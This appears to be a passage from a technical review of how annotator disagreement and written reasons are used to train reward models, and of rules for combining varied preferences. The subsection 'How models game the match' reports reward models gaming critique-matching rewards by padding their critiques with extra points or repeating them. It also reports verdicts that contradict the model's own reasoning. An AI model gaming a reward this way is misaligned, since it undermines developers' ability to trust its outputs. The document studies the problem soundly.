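On the same disputed items, reasoning models trained on verifiable rewards beat models trained on human feedback in only 18% of comparisons. Chain-of-thought prompting improved the human-feedback models' estimates in 70%. Forcing the reasoning models to produce longer reasoning rarely made a significant difference. Ni and colleagues read 40 examples and found that the reasoning models' responses usually relied on the assumption that everyone would apply the annotation guidelines in the same way, while the other models' responses took into account how people's backgrounds might differ. They suggest that training on problems with one right answer encourages this assumption.

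The finding is narrow. On a random sample of items, the reasoning models' estimates were closer to the human vote in 62% of comparisons, and they were not significantly worse at identifying which items people disagreed on. The disputed test set contained only items on which the minority made up at least a third of annotators. A model that answered "50%" every time would never be wrong by more than 17 percentage points on these items, so estimates near 50% score well. On disputed HelpSteer2 pairs, without worked examples, all three methods did worse than this constant answer would have, with average errors of 27 points for direct answers, 20 for chain-of-thought and 24 for the reasoning models.

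The same caution applies to another of their results. Small language models trained on thousands of human vote shares had an error of only 9 to 11 points on those pairs. But on a random sample of HelpSteer2, their predicted disagreement had a correlation of at most 0.02 with the actual disagreement. The small models had probably learned to predict about 50% for every pair, without learning which pairs people dispute. The large models did a little better, with a correlation of at most 0.23.

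Disagreement was easier to predict for hate speech, where the better of the two small models reached a correlation of 0.55, higher than any large model. It clearly learned something from human votes about which posts divide people, perhaps because particular words and topics do so reliably. Preferences between two competent answers may depend on readers' tastes in ways that are harder to detect from the text. The weak detection scores in *Diverging Preferences* fit this explanation.

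The reasoning models in the experiment were DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models trained to imitate it, all from early 2025, and current models are far more capable. But greater capability may not be enough to predict disagreement well, since larger models in the same experiment improved more reliably at predicting the majority's label than at predicting the split on disputed items. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) reports a similar gap for emotions. A developer who wants to know which preference pairs are disputed therefore still has to ask several people to judge each pair, at least in a sample large enough to check a model's predictions.

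## Whether models train better on reasons

The label "A" on the back-pain pair doesn't show which of the cautious answer's qualities decided the vote. If the label came with a reason, a model could learn which quality to credit. To test whether this helps, researchers have used reasons annotators wrote, true reasons a script attached to each label, or plausible reasons a language model wrote. Only experiments with annotators' own reasons can show that those reasons are worth keeping. Experiments with scripted reasons show how much accurate ones could help, and experiments with machine-written reasons show whether extra explanatory text helps.

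### One label, many explanations

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) describes a robot arm that should pick up a box big enough to store toys. In every comparison, the annotator sees a large red box and a small blue one, and prefers the large one. A reward model can fit all of these labels by rewarding red, and may then score a small red box above a large blue one. More comparisons of the same kind would not help, because size and color always go together. Adding the sentence "because it picks up the large box" shows that the preference is based on size.

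Their method, ReCouPLe, splits each reward into a part that the reason explains and a part that it doesn't. A frozen language model turns the reason into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A trainable network turns each video clip or movement record into a vector of the same length. The part of the clip's vector that lies along the reason is its projection:

reason part = ((clip · reason) / (reason · reason)) × reason

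The rest of the clip's vector is at right angles to the reason's vector. Multiplying each part by a vector for the task, such as "pick the larger cube", gives two scores that add up to the clip's reward.

Suppose the preferred clip leads by 3 points, of which 0.6 comes from the reason part and 2.4 from everything else. Ordinary training would change little, because the Bradley-Terry formula already gives that clip a 95% probability of being preferred. ReCouPLe applies the formula to the 0.6 alone, which gives 65%, so training increases the reason part's gap. It also penalizes the square of the 2.4, which brings the clips' scores on everything else closer together. A looser version only encourages the reason part's gap to be larger than the rest.

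The projection alone is not enough, because the network learns where to put each feature. If the larger cube were always red, the network could encode redness along the direction for "larger". The training tasks make this harder by repeating each reason with the colors reversed. For example, the larger cube is red when the robot picks up a cube and blue when it pushes one.

The experiments took place in simulation. A script labelled the clip with the larger cube as better and attached the reason "the cube is larger". Hwang and colleagues then swapped the colors and measured how often the reward model still scored the better clip higher. The results for the picking task were:

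| Training | Object positions, 2 tasks | Object positions, 4 tasks | Images, 2 tasks | Images, 4 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking task only, no reasons | 54% | 54% | 17% | 17% |
| All tasks, no reasons | 60% | 71% | 17% | 53% |
| All tasks, reason as an extra score to learn | 62% | 70% | 29% | 81% |
| ReCouPLe, strict version | 82% | 77% | 71% | 96% |

The paper claims up to 1.5 times the baselines' accuracy, which matches the ratio of 82% to 54%. But the 54% model was trained on only one task, and the improvement over a model trained on the same two tasks without reasons is about 1.4 times. With four tasks and object positions as input, ReCouPLe averaged 88% across the tasks and ordinary training 86%, probably because the more varied data was already enough for the ordinary model to separate size from color. Reasons helped most with images, where the ordinary model had learned to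 rely on color so heavily that it chose the wrong cube in five out of six pairs.

Reasons also helped with a task the reward model had not been trained on. After training on three tasks that involved pushing or avoiding a wall, the two versions of ReCouPLe ranked clips of a plain pick-and-place task with 66% and 63% accuracy, compared with 55% without reasons. Robots trained on these rewards did up to twice as well as the baselines. Not every label needed a reason. When the researchers kept only a quarter of the reasons in the two-task experiment, accuracy on picking fell from 82% to 78%.

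These reasons were always true and, in the cube tasks, complete. Most of the benefit came from penalizing everything outside the reason, which assumes the reason is complete. Without that penalty, average accuracy with two tasks fell from 87% to 73%, close to the 71% for training without reasons. ReCouPLe therefore works largely by teaching the model to ignore whatever the reason leaves out. This is safe when preferences are scripted to depend only on size. But Annotator 2, who mentioned only the warning signs, may also have cared about tone, and the penalty would teach the model to ignore it.

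### Right verdicts with the wrong critique

The strongest evidence that human reasons improve training comes from generative reward models, language models that write a critique of two responses before choosing the better one. Developers usually train them by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each verdict that matches the human label. Faulty working in mathematics rarely leads to the right number, but a guess between two responses is right half the time, so this training also reinforces many bad critiques.

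*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models reach the same verdict as humans but give a flawed critique. It used HelpSteer3, whose annotators wrote critiques as well as scores. When a model's verdict matched the human label, its critique was flawed in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for RM-R1, a small open model. In one example, a model correctly prefers one of two accounts of the French Revolution. Its critique calls both factually correct and praises the structure of the one it prefers, while the human critique points out historical errors in the other.

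A critique counts as "flawed" here if another AI model judged that its main points didn't match the human critique's closely enough. A critique could fail this test by making a different but valid point. The researchers checked the test against their own verdicts on 49 critiques. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched their verdicts on 92% of the critiques when it could compare the main points with the human critique's, and on 73% when it could not. For the cheaper GPT-5 mini, the figures were 86% and 49%. The sample is small and both models are now old, but the human critiques clearly contained information that these models could not supply themselves.

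The researchers' training method, RM-NLHF, adds a bonus for matching the human critique:

- −1 if the output has the wrong format
- 0 if the verdict is wrong
- 1 if the verdict is right but the critique doesn't match
- 1 + λ if the verdict is right and the critique matches, where λ is a bonus of at most 1.

A model's critique matches the human's if its F1 score is above 0.5. F1 combines precision, the share of the model's points that the human also made, with recall, the share of the human's points that the model found. If the human made two main points and the model made three, including both of the human's, precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. If only one of the model's three points matches, F1 is 0.4 and the model gets no bonus.

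The bonus provides a training signal when the label alone can't distinguish between critiques. For each pair, the model writes eight critiques, and training reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. If all eight verdicts are right, a label-only reward gives each critique a 1, so none beats the average and the model learns nothing. Adding a bonus of 0.5 for the three that match the human critique raises their reward to 1.5 and the average to about 1.19, so training favors those three.

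This rule preserves reasons but not disagreement. If the back-pain pair is labeled "A", a critique with annotator 5's argument about the cost of a visit gets no reward, however closely it matches what annotator 5 wrote, because its verdict differs from the label. Even when the verdict matches the label, the bonus depends on whose critique is the reference. A critique that praises the answer's warning signs matches annotator 2's critique but not that of annotator 3, who chose the same answer for its kindness.

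The main training set had 164,062 pairs, 36,255 of them with human critiques. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the bonus scored higher on all seven benchmarks than an otherwise identical model trained without it. The paper gives averages of 64.8% and 61.6%, but the first model's seven scores average 63.4%, so the gain is about 1.9 percentage points, not 3.2.

The effect on a finished chat model was larger. Wang and colleagues trained one chat model with each reward model and had four AI judges compare the chat models' answers. The judges preferred the version trained with critiques in 52% of comparisons and the other in 39%. The lead ranged from 5 to 23 percentage points depending on the judge. The preferred version also gave shorter answers, so the judges weren't just favoring length.

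### Extending critiques to pairs without them

Most preference datasets have no critiques, and using the bonus only where critiques exist doesn't work well. When the researchers hid the critiques for half of HelpSteer3 and applied the bonus only to the other half, the reward model did worse than with no bonus. They attribute this to the conflict between the two reward rules.

Their solution, MetaRM, is a second model that takes the prompt, both responses and a critique, and predicts the reward the critique should get. It learns from the pairs with human critiques, then supplies the bonus for the rest. As training changes how the reward model writes, MetaRM's predictions become less accurate, so the researchers keep updating it. In the half-and-half experiment, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 53.5% with a bonus on only half the pairs, 54.9% with a fixed MetaRM and 55.5% with an updated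 one. The updated version did about as well as training with human critiques for every pair.

Both halves came from the same dataset, so the test was easy. The researchers warn that HelpSteer3's critiques may not transfer to groups with different regional or cultural preferences. A MetaRM trained on one group's critiques would apply that group's standards to everyone's labels.

### How models game the match

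A model can exploit any automatic measure of a good critique. Wang and colleagues first tried rewarding recall alone, and the reward model learned to write far too many points. Suppose a human made three points and the model lists thirty, including those three. Recall is 100%, but precision is 10% and F1, which combines the two, is 18%. Rewarding F1 instead closed this loophole, but in long training runs the model began repeating the same critique. Its critique bonus rose while its verdicts got worse. The researchers then told the matching model to check for repetition first.

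Giving the bonus even when the verdict was wrong also lowered accuracy. When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded reasons without verdicts in a separate project, *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), their model began giving verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. A reward for critiques therefore needs to be tied to the label. Even then, a model could learn to write what annotators usually write without checking whether it is true of the response.

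### A stricter match

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* also uses the human critiques in HelpSteer3 but compares them with a reward model's reasons point by point. GPT-5 split each critique into separate points and removed generic ones. The reward model lists its own reasons, and another model matches them one-to-one with the human points, so a single vague reason can't count several times. The reward model's "rationale consistency" is the share of human points that its reasons match.

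One user in the dataset wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100. The human critic said that the losing response omitted the product's name, ran over 100 characters and used hashtags, and that the winner left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 made three of these four points. The smaller o3-mini chose the same winner but made none of them, and praised the winner's emoji. The paper calls this "deceptive alignment", a term that usually means a model is hiding its aims, but the example shows only that o3-mini gave poor reasons for the right verdict.

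The training reward is the verdict score (1 or 0) multiplied by a score for the list of reasons, so a right verdict gets no reward if none of the model's reasons match the human's. The list scores higher when matching reasons come earlier. If the human gave four reasons and the model matches two of them, the list scores 0.42 when the matches are first and third, and 0.16 when they are fourth and fifth.

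| Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters | Labels only | Labels and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| JudgeBench | 75.7% | 82.0% |
| Chat model trained with it, hard prompts | 19.1% | 21.2% |
| Chat model trained with it, creative writing | 62.0% | 69.1% |

RM-Bench and JudgeBench mostly test whether a judge can spot the response with an error, so the gains on these benchmarks show that human critiques teach a model to look for mistakes. They provide little evidence about questions of taste. The creative-writing result is more relevant to taste, but the researchers attribute it partly to prompts with checkable requirements, such as elements to include and word limits.

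Training on labels alone made the model's reasons less like people's. Rationale consistency fell from 25% to 21%, while training with reasons raised it to 37%. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62% under label-only training, and fell to almost zero with the combined reward. On creative writing, which different annotators had judged, the combined reward raised consistency by only 1.4 points, but label-only training lowered it by 7 points. The human reasons seem to have helped there more by preventing a decline than by teaching the model anything new.

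The best models tested reached only about 40%, and the researchers conclude that models can't yet replace people as a source of reasons. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much two people's critiques of the same pair overlap, since annotators who agree on a label often give different kinds of reasons.

### When the bonus makes no difference

A later comparison casts doubt on simple bonuses for matching critiques. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) retrained two earlier methods and compared them with label-only training. They used 60,000 pairs, of which 12,000, all from HelpSteer3, had human critiques. They averaged each method's scores over seven benchmarks.

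| Training | Pairs used | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitating the human critiques | 12,000 | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| Labels only | 60,000 | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Bonus for rationale consistency | 12,000 | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| RM-NLHF | 60,000 | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 60,000 | 69.2 | 70.3 |

RM-NLHF gained 0.3 points on one model and lost 0.2 on the other, so its bonus had no clear benefit. However, this test used a third as many critiques as the original study, and different base models. Researchers also have less incentive to tune a rival's method than their own. The rationale-consistency method needs a critique for every pair, so it used only a fifth of the data, yet it came close to label-only training. No label-only model was trained on the same 12,000 pairs, so it's unclear whether the critiques made up for the missing labels. Simply teaching a model to write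 like the annotators was unreliable and made the smaller model worse.

EnGRICH instead uses a model to turn each human critique into a checklist of points that a good critique of that pair should cover. A second model learns from these examples to write checklists for new pairs, and a third marks each point in a critique as covered, missing or wrong. If a critique covers three of five points, omits one and gets one wrong, its score is 6/9, or 0.67. When every critique the reward model writes for a pair leads to the wrong verdict, the reward model revises one of them using the marked checklist, but isn't told which verdict is right. A revision that reaches the right verdict becomes a training example.

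It beat label-only training by about 3 points on both models, and the chat models trained with it also did better. When Li and colleagues raised the number of human critiques from zero to 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 while keeping all the labels, performance improved consistently. This is the most direct evidence that human critiques add something to labels, because nothing else about the data changed.

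The gain required more than the human critiques, however. In one variant on Gemma3-12B, the researchers stopped training the checklist writer once it had learned from the critiques, and the average score was 66.7, slightly below training on labels alone. In the full method, the checklist writer also keeps learning from ordinary labels, by finding points that separate critiques with right verdicts from those with wrong ones. In another variant, the checklists guided training only on the pairs that had human critiques, and the average was 67.4, the same as with labels alone. A few thousand critiques seem useful mainly as a starting point that a model can extend to many other pairs.

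### Reasons from a menu

Tagging a preference with a reason takes less effort than writing a critique. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected 350 human comparisons of a simulated robot's routes around obstacles, tagged with reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". Their reward model predicts both the preferred route and its tags from the same internal features, so learning the tags should steer the model towards features that people care about.

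They also tested a penalty that involves no reasons and discourages large rewards and sudden changes in reward. The table gives the share of runs in which the robot reached its goal safely, and a score from three annotators who compared routes without knowing which method had produced them. The learned reward had a weight of 0.1 or 0.2 relative to the task reward.

| Reward model trained on | Success, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 | Annotators' score, weight 0.1 | Annotators' score, weight 0.2 |
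|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 67% | 65% | 33% | 23% |
| Preferences and tags | 73% | 68% | 65% | 67% |
| Preferences and penalty | 75% | 82% | 68% | 82% |
| All three | 78% | 73% | 67% | 80% |

Tags clearly improved on preferences alone, but the penalty did at least as well without anyone having to give a reason. Adding tags to the penalty raised success at one weight and lowered it at the other. The reward model was probably overfitting its roughly 315 training comparisons, so almost anything that constrained it might have helped. Researchers who compare reasons only with bare preferences can therefore attribute to the reasons a benefit that a standard technical fix would also provide.

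### Reasons that nobody gave

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, added explanations to DPO. Language models wrote all of the explanations. In the main experiments, the model in training had written its own, after learning which response had won. The new penalty has two parts:

penalty = DPO penalty − γ × ln P(reason | prompt, both responses, which one won)

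The second part is small when the model assigns the explanation a high probability, so the model learns both to follow each preference and to explain it. The weight γ sets how much this part counts.

On one dataset, ordinary DPO needed about 9,000 pairs to beat the starting model in 60% of comparisons, with GPT-4o as the judge. DPO with explanations needed 3,000, and it passed 66% with more data. Its answers also had an average length of 364, compared with 2,021. Just and colleagues observe that answers become much shorter when the explanations mention conciseness, which suggests that the explanations affected which quality the model learned. But practice at writing short explanations might also have made the answers shorter.

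This threefold saving can matter to a developer with few labels, but it is not evidence for preserving human reasons. The explanations contained no information about the annotators beyond what was already in the responses and the label, so they couldn't reveal a reason like annotator 3's.

The study does show how much damage bad reasons can do. When the researchers shuffled the explanations so that each belonged to a different pair, the resulting model won less than 1% of comparisons against the model trained on the original explanations. A model trained on explanations with their meaning reversed won 10%. Every explanation was wrong in both tests, whereas human reasons are more likely to be a mixture of accurate, incomplete and invented ones. The tests therefore don't show how many incomplete or invented reasons training can tolerate.

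Some developers use machine-written reasons even when human ones are available. *RightDiff* (2026) trains a generative reward model on several datasets, including HelpSteer3 with its human rationales. A Qwen model with 397 billion parameters writes the reasons used in training. It lists the differences between two responses, writes criteria without seeing them, applies the criteria and gives a verdict. The researchers discard any record whose verdict contradicts the dataset's label or whose quotations don't appear in the responses. These checks catch invented evidence, but a reason can pass both and still differ from the annotator's.

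### When a vote is enough

*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback*, a survey from August 2026, reports that in HelpSteer3, one annotator's binary choice holds most of the information needed to predict the majority's choice for the same pair. Scores and written reasons add only a little.

This result is partly arithmetic, because each annotator's vote helps determine the majority. Even if three annotators chose at random, each would match the majority 75% of the time. The analysis also covers only which of two known responses won. The red and blue boxes show how a reward model trained on a perfect record of past votes can still predict new ones wrongly.

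The written reasons revealed much more about the strength of a preference. Given the direction of the vote, they provided 0.89 bits of information about whether the preference was slight or strong, compared with essentially zero when the researchers shuffled the reasons. (One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) Some annotators may have just repeated their rating in words such as "slightly better". A developer who stores the ratings already has this information, so the finding matters most for datasets that keep only the winner.

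The survey also says that language feedback explains disagreement between annotators, but the researchers tested this using the texts of the two responses, not the annotators' reasons. They excluded the reasons because a reason written to defend a vote would reveal the vote. The response texts explained about 10% of the variation in disagreement overall, and under 2% for coding and general requests. This supports the earlier finding that disagreement is hard to predict from the responses, but it doesn't show how much the reasons would explain.

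## How varied judgments and reasons are combined into one target

A developer who keeps all five votes on the back-pain pair, with the reason for each, still has to choose how to combine them eventually. But the developer can first try several rules on the same data and see whom each one favours.

### Scoring responses with people's own criteria

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI dataset that stores people's reasons as rubric items, which are explicit criteria that a response can meet or fail. About 1,000 participants from 19 countries each saw up to 20 invented prompts on which people's values differ, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. For each prompt, they ranked four responses that a model had written from different points of view. They then rated six criteria from −10 (the response should avoid this) to +10 (it should do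 this). They could also write and rate their own criteria, but other participants never saw these, so each has only its author's rating.

The researchers used language models to remove unusable criteria, such as "+1" or a demand to both be neutral and take a side. That left 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, which they released in two versions. CoVal-full keeps all the criteria, including those that contradict each other, with an average of 15.4 per prompt. CoVal-core keeps at most four per prompt. To make it, the researchers used language models and human review to reword every criterion as something to aim for, merge duplicates, and select the highest-rated criteria that one response could satisfy together.

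One prompt asks about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. In CoVal-full, one criterion would limit the answer to economics, without moral or religious commentary, while two others would add relevant Islamic context and the effects on gender equality. Of these three, CoVal-core keeps only the gender equality criterion, which removes the conflict by leaving out the preference for a purely economic answer.

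To score a response with CoVal-full, Hitzig and colleagues give each criterion a weight:

weight = average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

A response's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the highest total that any response could reach. Suppose 16 people give "lists warning signs" an average rating of +6, and one person writes "mentions the cost of a visit" and rates it +9. The first criterion's weight is 6 times the fourth root of 16, or 12, and the second's is 9. A response that meets only the first scores 12/21, or 0.57.

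The fourth root is a compromise between two simpler rules. Adding up everyone's ratings would give the warning signs 96 and the cost 9, so the lone author would hardly matter. Averaging them would let the lone author outweigh the other 16 people by 9 to 6. The choice of rule has large effects because so many criteria have a single rater. If all six prepared criteria survived cleaning, about nine of the 15 on a typical prompt come from one person each. Hitzig and colleagues say their rule is not necessarily the best, and that they released the raw data partly so that others could try alternatives.

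The rule also hides some of the disagreement that CoVal-full preserves. If eight people rate "takes a clear position" at +8 and eight others rate it at −8, the average is zero, so the criterion gets no weight, as if nobody cared about it.

CoVal-core has a simpler score, which is the share of its criteria that the response meets.

### Why four criteria predicted as well as fifteen

To test the scores on new responses, Hitzig and colleagues recruited 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part in the original study. They used 140 of the prompts, and participants ranked three responses to each: the crowd's earlier favourite, a rewrite of it that incorporated up to three criteria from CoVal-full, and a rewrite aimed only at general helpfulness and clarity.

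Participants preferred the higher-scoring of two responses a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The result was similar for both versions of CoVal, and for new and returning participants. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking more often, on 75% of pairs for CoVal-full and 76% for CoVal-core. The figure for individuals is lower partly because they disagree with each other. If a pair splits people 60 to 40, a score that favors the majority's choice matches only 60% of individual choices.

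CoVal-core therefore did as well as CoVal-full with about a quarter of the criteria. A developer who wants to predict the crowd's average ranking of similar responses seems to lose little by pruning. The discarded criteria may still be useful, but this test was unlikely to show it. The target was an average, which a minority's criteria are unlikely to help predict. All three responses were also derived from the crowd's favourite, so none was written to suit people who had disliked it. The CoVal-full score had already averaged conflicting ratings together. The two versions also ordered about 90% of pairs the same way, so neither could do much better than the other.

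A more revealing test would use each person's own ratings to predict that person's rankings of responses that appeal to different groups. The scores matched the crowd's ranking less well on the original four responses, which were more varied. They agreed on 61% of pairs for CoVal-full and 58% for CoVal-core, even though the same people had supplied both the ratings and the rankings. Hitzig and colleagues caution that the two studies are hard to compare because the sets of responses differed.

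The criteria are more useful for explaining a score. One parent asked for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". GPT-5 Thinking met all four core criteria. GPT-5 Chat met two, because it did not encourage the parent to express unconditional love or supply several conversation starters and a short script. A developer who thinks encouraging unconditional love isn't a model's role can delete that criterion and recalculate, which a bare preference for one response would not allow. GPT-5 Thinking still leads, by 3/3 to 2/3. If the developer also deletes the criterion about the script, the two models tie.

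Training a model to maximise such a score would be riskier than using the score for diagnosis. Hitzig and colleagues warn that a model could learn to satisfy each item superficially with a long, checklist-like answer, and that training could amplify a harmful criterion that the crowd liked.

### From reasons to a written rule

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company had already used the same participants' answers to revise its Model Spec. A reasoning model ranked the four responses to each prompt by how well they followed the Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

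OpenAI tried two ways of turning these gaps into proposed changes to the Spec. In the automated version, a reasoning model read the rankings and the participants' written justifications, proposed changes, and kept those that brought the Spec-based rankings closer to the crowd's. In the other version, a researcher read the feedback and drafted the changes, and a model then checked whether participants' justifications supported, contradicted or did not address each one. The researcher noticed in one conversation that people would want the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But no researcher could read the feedback of a much larger crowd this way.

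After internal review, OpenAI adopted some of the proposals in August 2025, deferred others, and set aside the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. It held back mostly because of risks that participants could not see when they judged one conversation at a time. For instance, a permissive rule on political content might allow targeted persuasion on a mass scale. Participants who judged responses involving erotica did not have to consider children's safety or users' emotional reliance on a chatbot.

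These are good reasons not to treat a crowd's rankings as binding. They also mean that OpenAI decided which of the public's reasons would count. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. It concentrated on shared preferences and left the disagreements among participants for future research.

### The same scores, different winners

Suppose the five annotators score three answers to the back-pain question on a scale from 0 to 10. The third is a compromise that recommends self-care tonight and an appointment if the pain hasn't eased in a week.

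| Answer | Annotators 1, 2 and 3 each give | Annotators 4 and 5 each give | Mean | Median | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 8 | 1 | 5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Direct | 4 | 10 | 6.4 | 4 | 4 |
| Compromise | 6 | 5 | 5.6 | 6 | 5 |

The direct answer has the highest mean score because annotators 4 and 5 rate it so highly. The cautious answer has the highest median and would also win a majority vote. Under a max-min rule, which protects whoever is worst off, the compromise wins because nobody scores it below 5.

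The median doesn't reflect how far the other scores are from it, so it would be the same if annotators 4 and 5 gave the cautious answer a 7 instead of a 1. The max-min rule doesn't take group size into account. It would still choose the compromise if 1,000 people shared the first group's view and only two shared the second's. The mean uses every score, but using it requires assuming that one person's 10 expresses as much satisfaction as another's.

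A developer can also choose a jury, as in the jury learning system described earlier. If the jury has equal numbers from both groups, the direct answer has the highest mean, at 7. If it has four members from the first group and one from the second, the cautious answer does, at 6.6. The scores and the rule are the same in both cases, so the developer's choice of jury decides the result.

With a separate model for each group, the first group gets the cautious answer and the second gets the direct one, which raises the mean to 8.8. However, the developer has to know which group each user belongs to. If the system sorts users correctly with probability p, the mean is 2.8 + 6p, so separate models beat the best single answer only when p is above 0.6.

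Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, point out that separate models may also divide people unnecessarily, and that some institutions, such as a national government, may need one system for everyone. Halpern and colleagues add that tailoring a model to each user can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe.

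The last option is a reply that states the disagreement. Conitzer and colleagues suggest using a voting rule that picks several winners and merging them into one response that presents them as typical answers. In the back-pain case, the reply could give the arguments for seeing a doctor now and for waiting, and explain what might favour one over the other. Nobody has scored such a reply, so we can't tell from the table whether it would win. If everyone gave it a 7, it would win under both the mean and the max-min rule, but the median would still favour the cautious answer. If everyone found it evasive and gave it a 4, it would not win under any of the three. This approach is also a poor way to handle factual errors, since a reply shouldn't present a false medical claim as one of several typical views.

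Asking people only for rankings doesn't remove the problem. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which three established voting methods each choose a different winner. Option C has the fewest first places, so instant-runoff voting eliminates it first and then elects A. But only four voters rank C last, so C wins under the Borda count. The third method, ranked pairs, elects B. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule except one that follows a single person can always turn people's rankings into a consistent group ranking, respect unanimous preferences, and compare any two options using only how people rank those two.

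Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, compared several rules for combining real preferences, including those of 2,387 annotators from the Community Alignment dataset. They estimated how much each annotator would gain or lose from a model trained under each rule, compared with a model that chose between responses at random. Maximising average welfare, pooling everyone's votes as ordinary training does, and following a randomly chosen annotator each left some people worse off than the random model did. Setting a minimum level of welfare for everyone protected these people, but the average fell as the minimum rose. Most of that decrease came from a small number of annotators whose preferences were hard to reconcile with everyone else's.

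This is useful evidence that the choice of rule affects real groups, not only invented ones. But the estimates describe each response with just 15 features, so they may miss some of what the annotators cared about. An annotator who answered carelessly could also look like someone with unusual preferences, and a rule that protects the worst-off would then reduce other people's welfare to accommodate those careless answers.

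### Combining reasons in a group statement

Another approach is to combine people's reasons in words before anyone votes. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system for this at Google DeepMind. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the theorist Jürgen Habermas. Groups of about five people in the United Kingdom used it to discuss questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

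1. Each person privately writes a short opinion, usually with reasons.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from the opinions.
3. A reward model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predictions to select the best ones.
4. The participants rank the selected statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
5. Each person writes a critique of the winner. The system drafts revised statements from the critiques, and the group ranks those too.

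People's reasons shape the drafts, but votes decide which draft wins, so the voting rule matters. Under some rules, adding near-copies of an option can change the result, which is a particular danger when a model writes the options. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of a group in which 52% prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, its supporters may split 26 to 26, and the Indian restaurant wins with 48%. The Habermas Machine uses a rule that near-copies can't distort in this way, but the Borda count, which ordinary reward-model training resembles, lacks this protection.

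To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators weren't professionals, but the researchers gave them training and promised them a bonus for popular statements. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were about 20% longer, but participants endorsed them more strongly even after the researchers adjusted for length.

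Critiques improved the statements further. Participants preferred the revised version to the first one in 64% to 68% of cases across three sets of groups. They may have preferred it because they had put more work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which some revisions were made without using the critiques. Participants ranked those lower, which is good evidence that the content of their objections mattered.

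The results for minority views are mixed. Outside judges thought the machine's statements captured the majority's view better than the human mediators' did, but found no significant difference in whether the two included the minority's view. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) summarises an analysis of the wording in the same experiments. The first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, and the revised ones gave minority opinions more than their share. Support for the majority's position still rose during the process, so some dissenters may change their minds even when a statement gives their views plenty of space. The researchers found no sign that bias in the statements caused these shifts, but this doesn't show whether people were persuaded by better arguments or drawn towards the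 group.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, and that Habermas did not think discussion should aim at consensus. *Habermolt* (2026) describes two alternatives to seeking consensus. Pol.is, an online platform, groups participants by how they vote on each other's statements, mapping their disagreement without trying to resolve it. A method by Fish and colleagues selects a set of statements that represents people's opinions in proportion to how common they are.

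For the back-pain question, a group statement might be "Say what to do tonight, list the symptoms that need urgent care, and don't assume that a visit is free." All five annotators might accept this even though they disagree about the original pair, and a developer could use it as a rule for many similar questions. The idea is promising for preference data, but the Habermas Machine experiments were about public policy and did not test whether such statements are good targets for training a chat model.

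### When the summary leaves people out

A developer with thousands of written reasons might ask a language model to summarise them. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on ten questions, with 300 opinions on each. The models' summaries systematically under-represented minority opinions, and the order of the opinions in the prompt also affected the results.

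The researchers had 4,500 other people write their own opinion on a question and then rate how well a summary represented it. General-purpose AI judges were poor substitutes for these people, because the correlation between their ratings and the human ratings never exceeded 0.4. The researchers therefore trained a small judge on 3,600 of the human ratings, and it reached a correlation of about 0.48. The comparison of the 18 models relies on this judge, so the exact size of the bias is uncertain.

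The Habermas Machine predicts every participant's reaction to every draft, a safeguard that a plain summary lacks. In their later paper, Tessler and colleagues report that the simulated election based on these predictions contributed most to the statements' popularity. But the predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to explain their views, and those people would then lose influence without knowing it. The researchers suggest showing participants the predictions and letting them correct mistakes.

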